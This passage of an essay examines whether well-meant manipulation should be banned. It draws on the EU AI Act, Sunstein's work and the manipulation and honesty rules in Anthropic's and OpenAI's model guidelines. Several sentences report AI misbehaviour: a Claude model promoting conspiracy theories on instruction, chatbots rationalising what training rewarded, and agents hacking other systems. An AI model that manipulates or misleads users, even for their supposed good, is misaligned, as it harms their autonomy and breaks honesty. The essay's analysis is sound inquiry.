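Regulators have barely begun to enforce these rules. About a year after the original bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. The forum dates the power to enforce the bans from August 2025, whereas the European Commission dates the enforcement rules from August 2026. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported on a case involving Anthropic and OpenAI, but it concerned AI agents that had hacked other systems, not manipulation.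 So no court has yet decided whether a company's good aim matters under Article 5(1)(a).

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated, which would protect people from companies and officials whether or not they use AI. He defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity to choose, so influence with a kind aim can still be manipulation.

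Sunstein had set out two grounds for such a right in a 2021 article, *Manipulation as Theft*. One is the Kantian objection that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The other is the welfare-based objection that manipulators replace people's own choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about people's lives than the people themselves do.

Both grounds cover well-meaning manipulators. The second is particularly useful against them because it gives a reason to distrust their claim to know what is best. The guide's makers know that writing letters does most people good, but unlike Maya, they don't know that her father is still angry about an old quarrel. This argument is weaker when the influencer does know better, as the father in the Lotus Sutra did about the fire. Someone who cares only about welfare would have to allow manipulation in at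 least some of those cases, while the Kantian could still object.

Sunstein is more cautious about turning the moral right into a legal one. A general ban on manipulation could be too vague and too broad, and the law doesn't forbid lying or unkindness as such. He recommends starting with particular practices, especially those that amount to taking people's money by trickery. That would clearly cover a company that hides the cost of a subscription but not the worried brother, although his sister would have the same moral right as the company's customers.

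Like the EU's approach, this leaves most well-meant manipulation unpunished without denying that it is manipulation. The EU describes manipulative techniques in general terms and requires serious harm, whereas Sunstein would have lawmakers name the practices one at a time. A list of practices is easier to obey, but companies can invent tricks that aren't on it.

### What AI companies tell their models

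AI companies also write rules for their own models, and these can be stricter than the law because they don't require proof of harm. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses to train them. The constitution tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their "rational agency". Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is "accurate and relevant".

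These conditions are close to Noggle's ideals. The message about sixty visits would meet them if Claude were offering to help Maya write to her parents, but not if it were trying to get her to watch a video or do her stretches. The exaggerated message would not meet them, whatever Claude was offering.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude prohibits manipulation even when it would benefit the user. It also rules out white lies that many people consider harmless, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. One passage bars businesses from having Claude manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency, but the general rule against manipulation isn't limited to such cases. Honesty isn't one of the constitution's absolute constraints, although Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

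Kindness can still affect what Claude chooses to mention. In an example from Anthropic, someone's pet has died of an illness that a vet could have caught in time, and they ask whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't say they could have done nothing, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that their grief shows how much they cared. A nurse who followed this rule couldn't tell a confused resident that her dead husband was at the cottage, but could ask her what he was like.

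The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, say that the assistant must not steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and they count psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as ways of steering. This wording leaves more room for argument about kind influence. If Maya has said she wants to write to her parents more often, an assistant that frightens her into doing so is arguably pursuing her agenda. Renzo would reply that the assistant has made her goal its own and is still imposing it on her.

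A separate rule on honesty closes much of the gap. By default, the assistant shouldn't mislead users by saying false things or withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Explicit instructions can override this default, as when a user wants to play a game that involves bluffing, but the exception doesn't extend to misleading people for their own good. Anthropic likewise doesn't count it as lying when Claude plays a role the user has set up.

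Rules like these are evidence of what a company wants, but they don't show how its models behave. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the new constitution, yet it promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to. This shows that a written rule may not be enough, though it doesn't show how often the model would mislead people without such instructions.

### Whether a rule should mention the aim

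Rule-makers have two good reasons to leave the final aim out of their rules. First, it is hard to prove, particularly when a company's founders want to help people, its investors want revenue and its software learns from clicks. The European Commission observes that companies seldom disclose a manipulative objective in the information they supply. Second, a good aim is easy to claim. If it exempted a company from the ban, a video platform could call itself a service for relaxing after work and keep sending the same messages.

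The difficulty of proving intent isn't decisive by itself, since courts regularly infer what people intended from what they did. Records of the guide's testing could show that a designer had pointed out the exaggeration and that her managers kept it because it led more people to accept. That would be evidence that they immediately aimed to make Maya more afraid than she had reason to be, but it would leave open whether they did this for Maya's sake or the company's. A rule against misleading people doesn't require anyone to find out which.

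If a company told its AI model that it could manipulate people for their own good, the model might learn to describe any manipulation as being for their good, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbots justified whatever their training rewarded. Whenever the model reassured them, users would also have to wonder whether it had decided they were better off not knowing the truth.

The main argument for keeping aim in the rules is Noggle's old objection that a list of banned techniques would forbid therapy and honest moral appeals along with their manipulative counterparts. A rule about effects alone would have a similar problem, because good therapy and honest appeals change what people do, sometimes painfully.

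The existing rules mostly protect therapy and moral appeals, but they don't exempt people just for meaning well. A therapist needs her patient's consent and has to follow professional standards, and a speaker has to appeal to emotions that fit the facts. These conditions work less well for someone who can't consent, such as the confused nursing-home resident. A relative or guardian may be able to consent to treatment on her behalf, but it is harder to say who could agree to let a chatbot tell her that her husband is alive. An exception for her might be justified, but it would be safer to base it on what she can understand and who supervises the chatbot than on its makers' good intentions.

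Under the AI Act, a company's state of mind matters more in setting the fine than in deciding whether the company broke the ban. Article 99 requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, what it did to reduce the harm and whether it gained financially. If two companies broke the ban by sending the same dangerous advice, the one that made an honest mistake and quickly corrected it might therefore pay much less.
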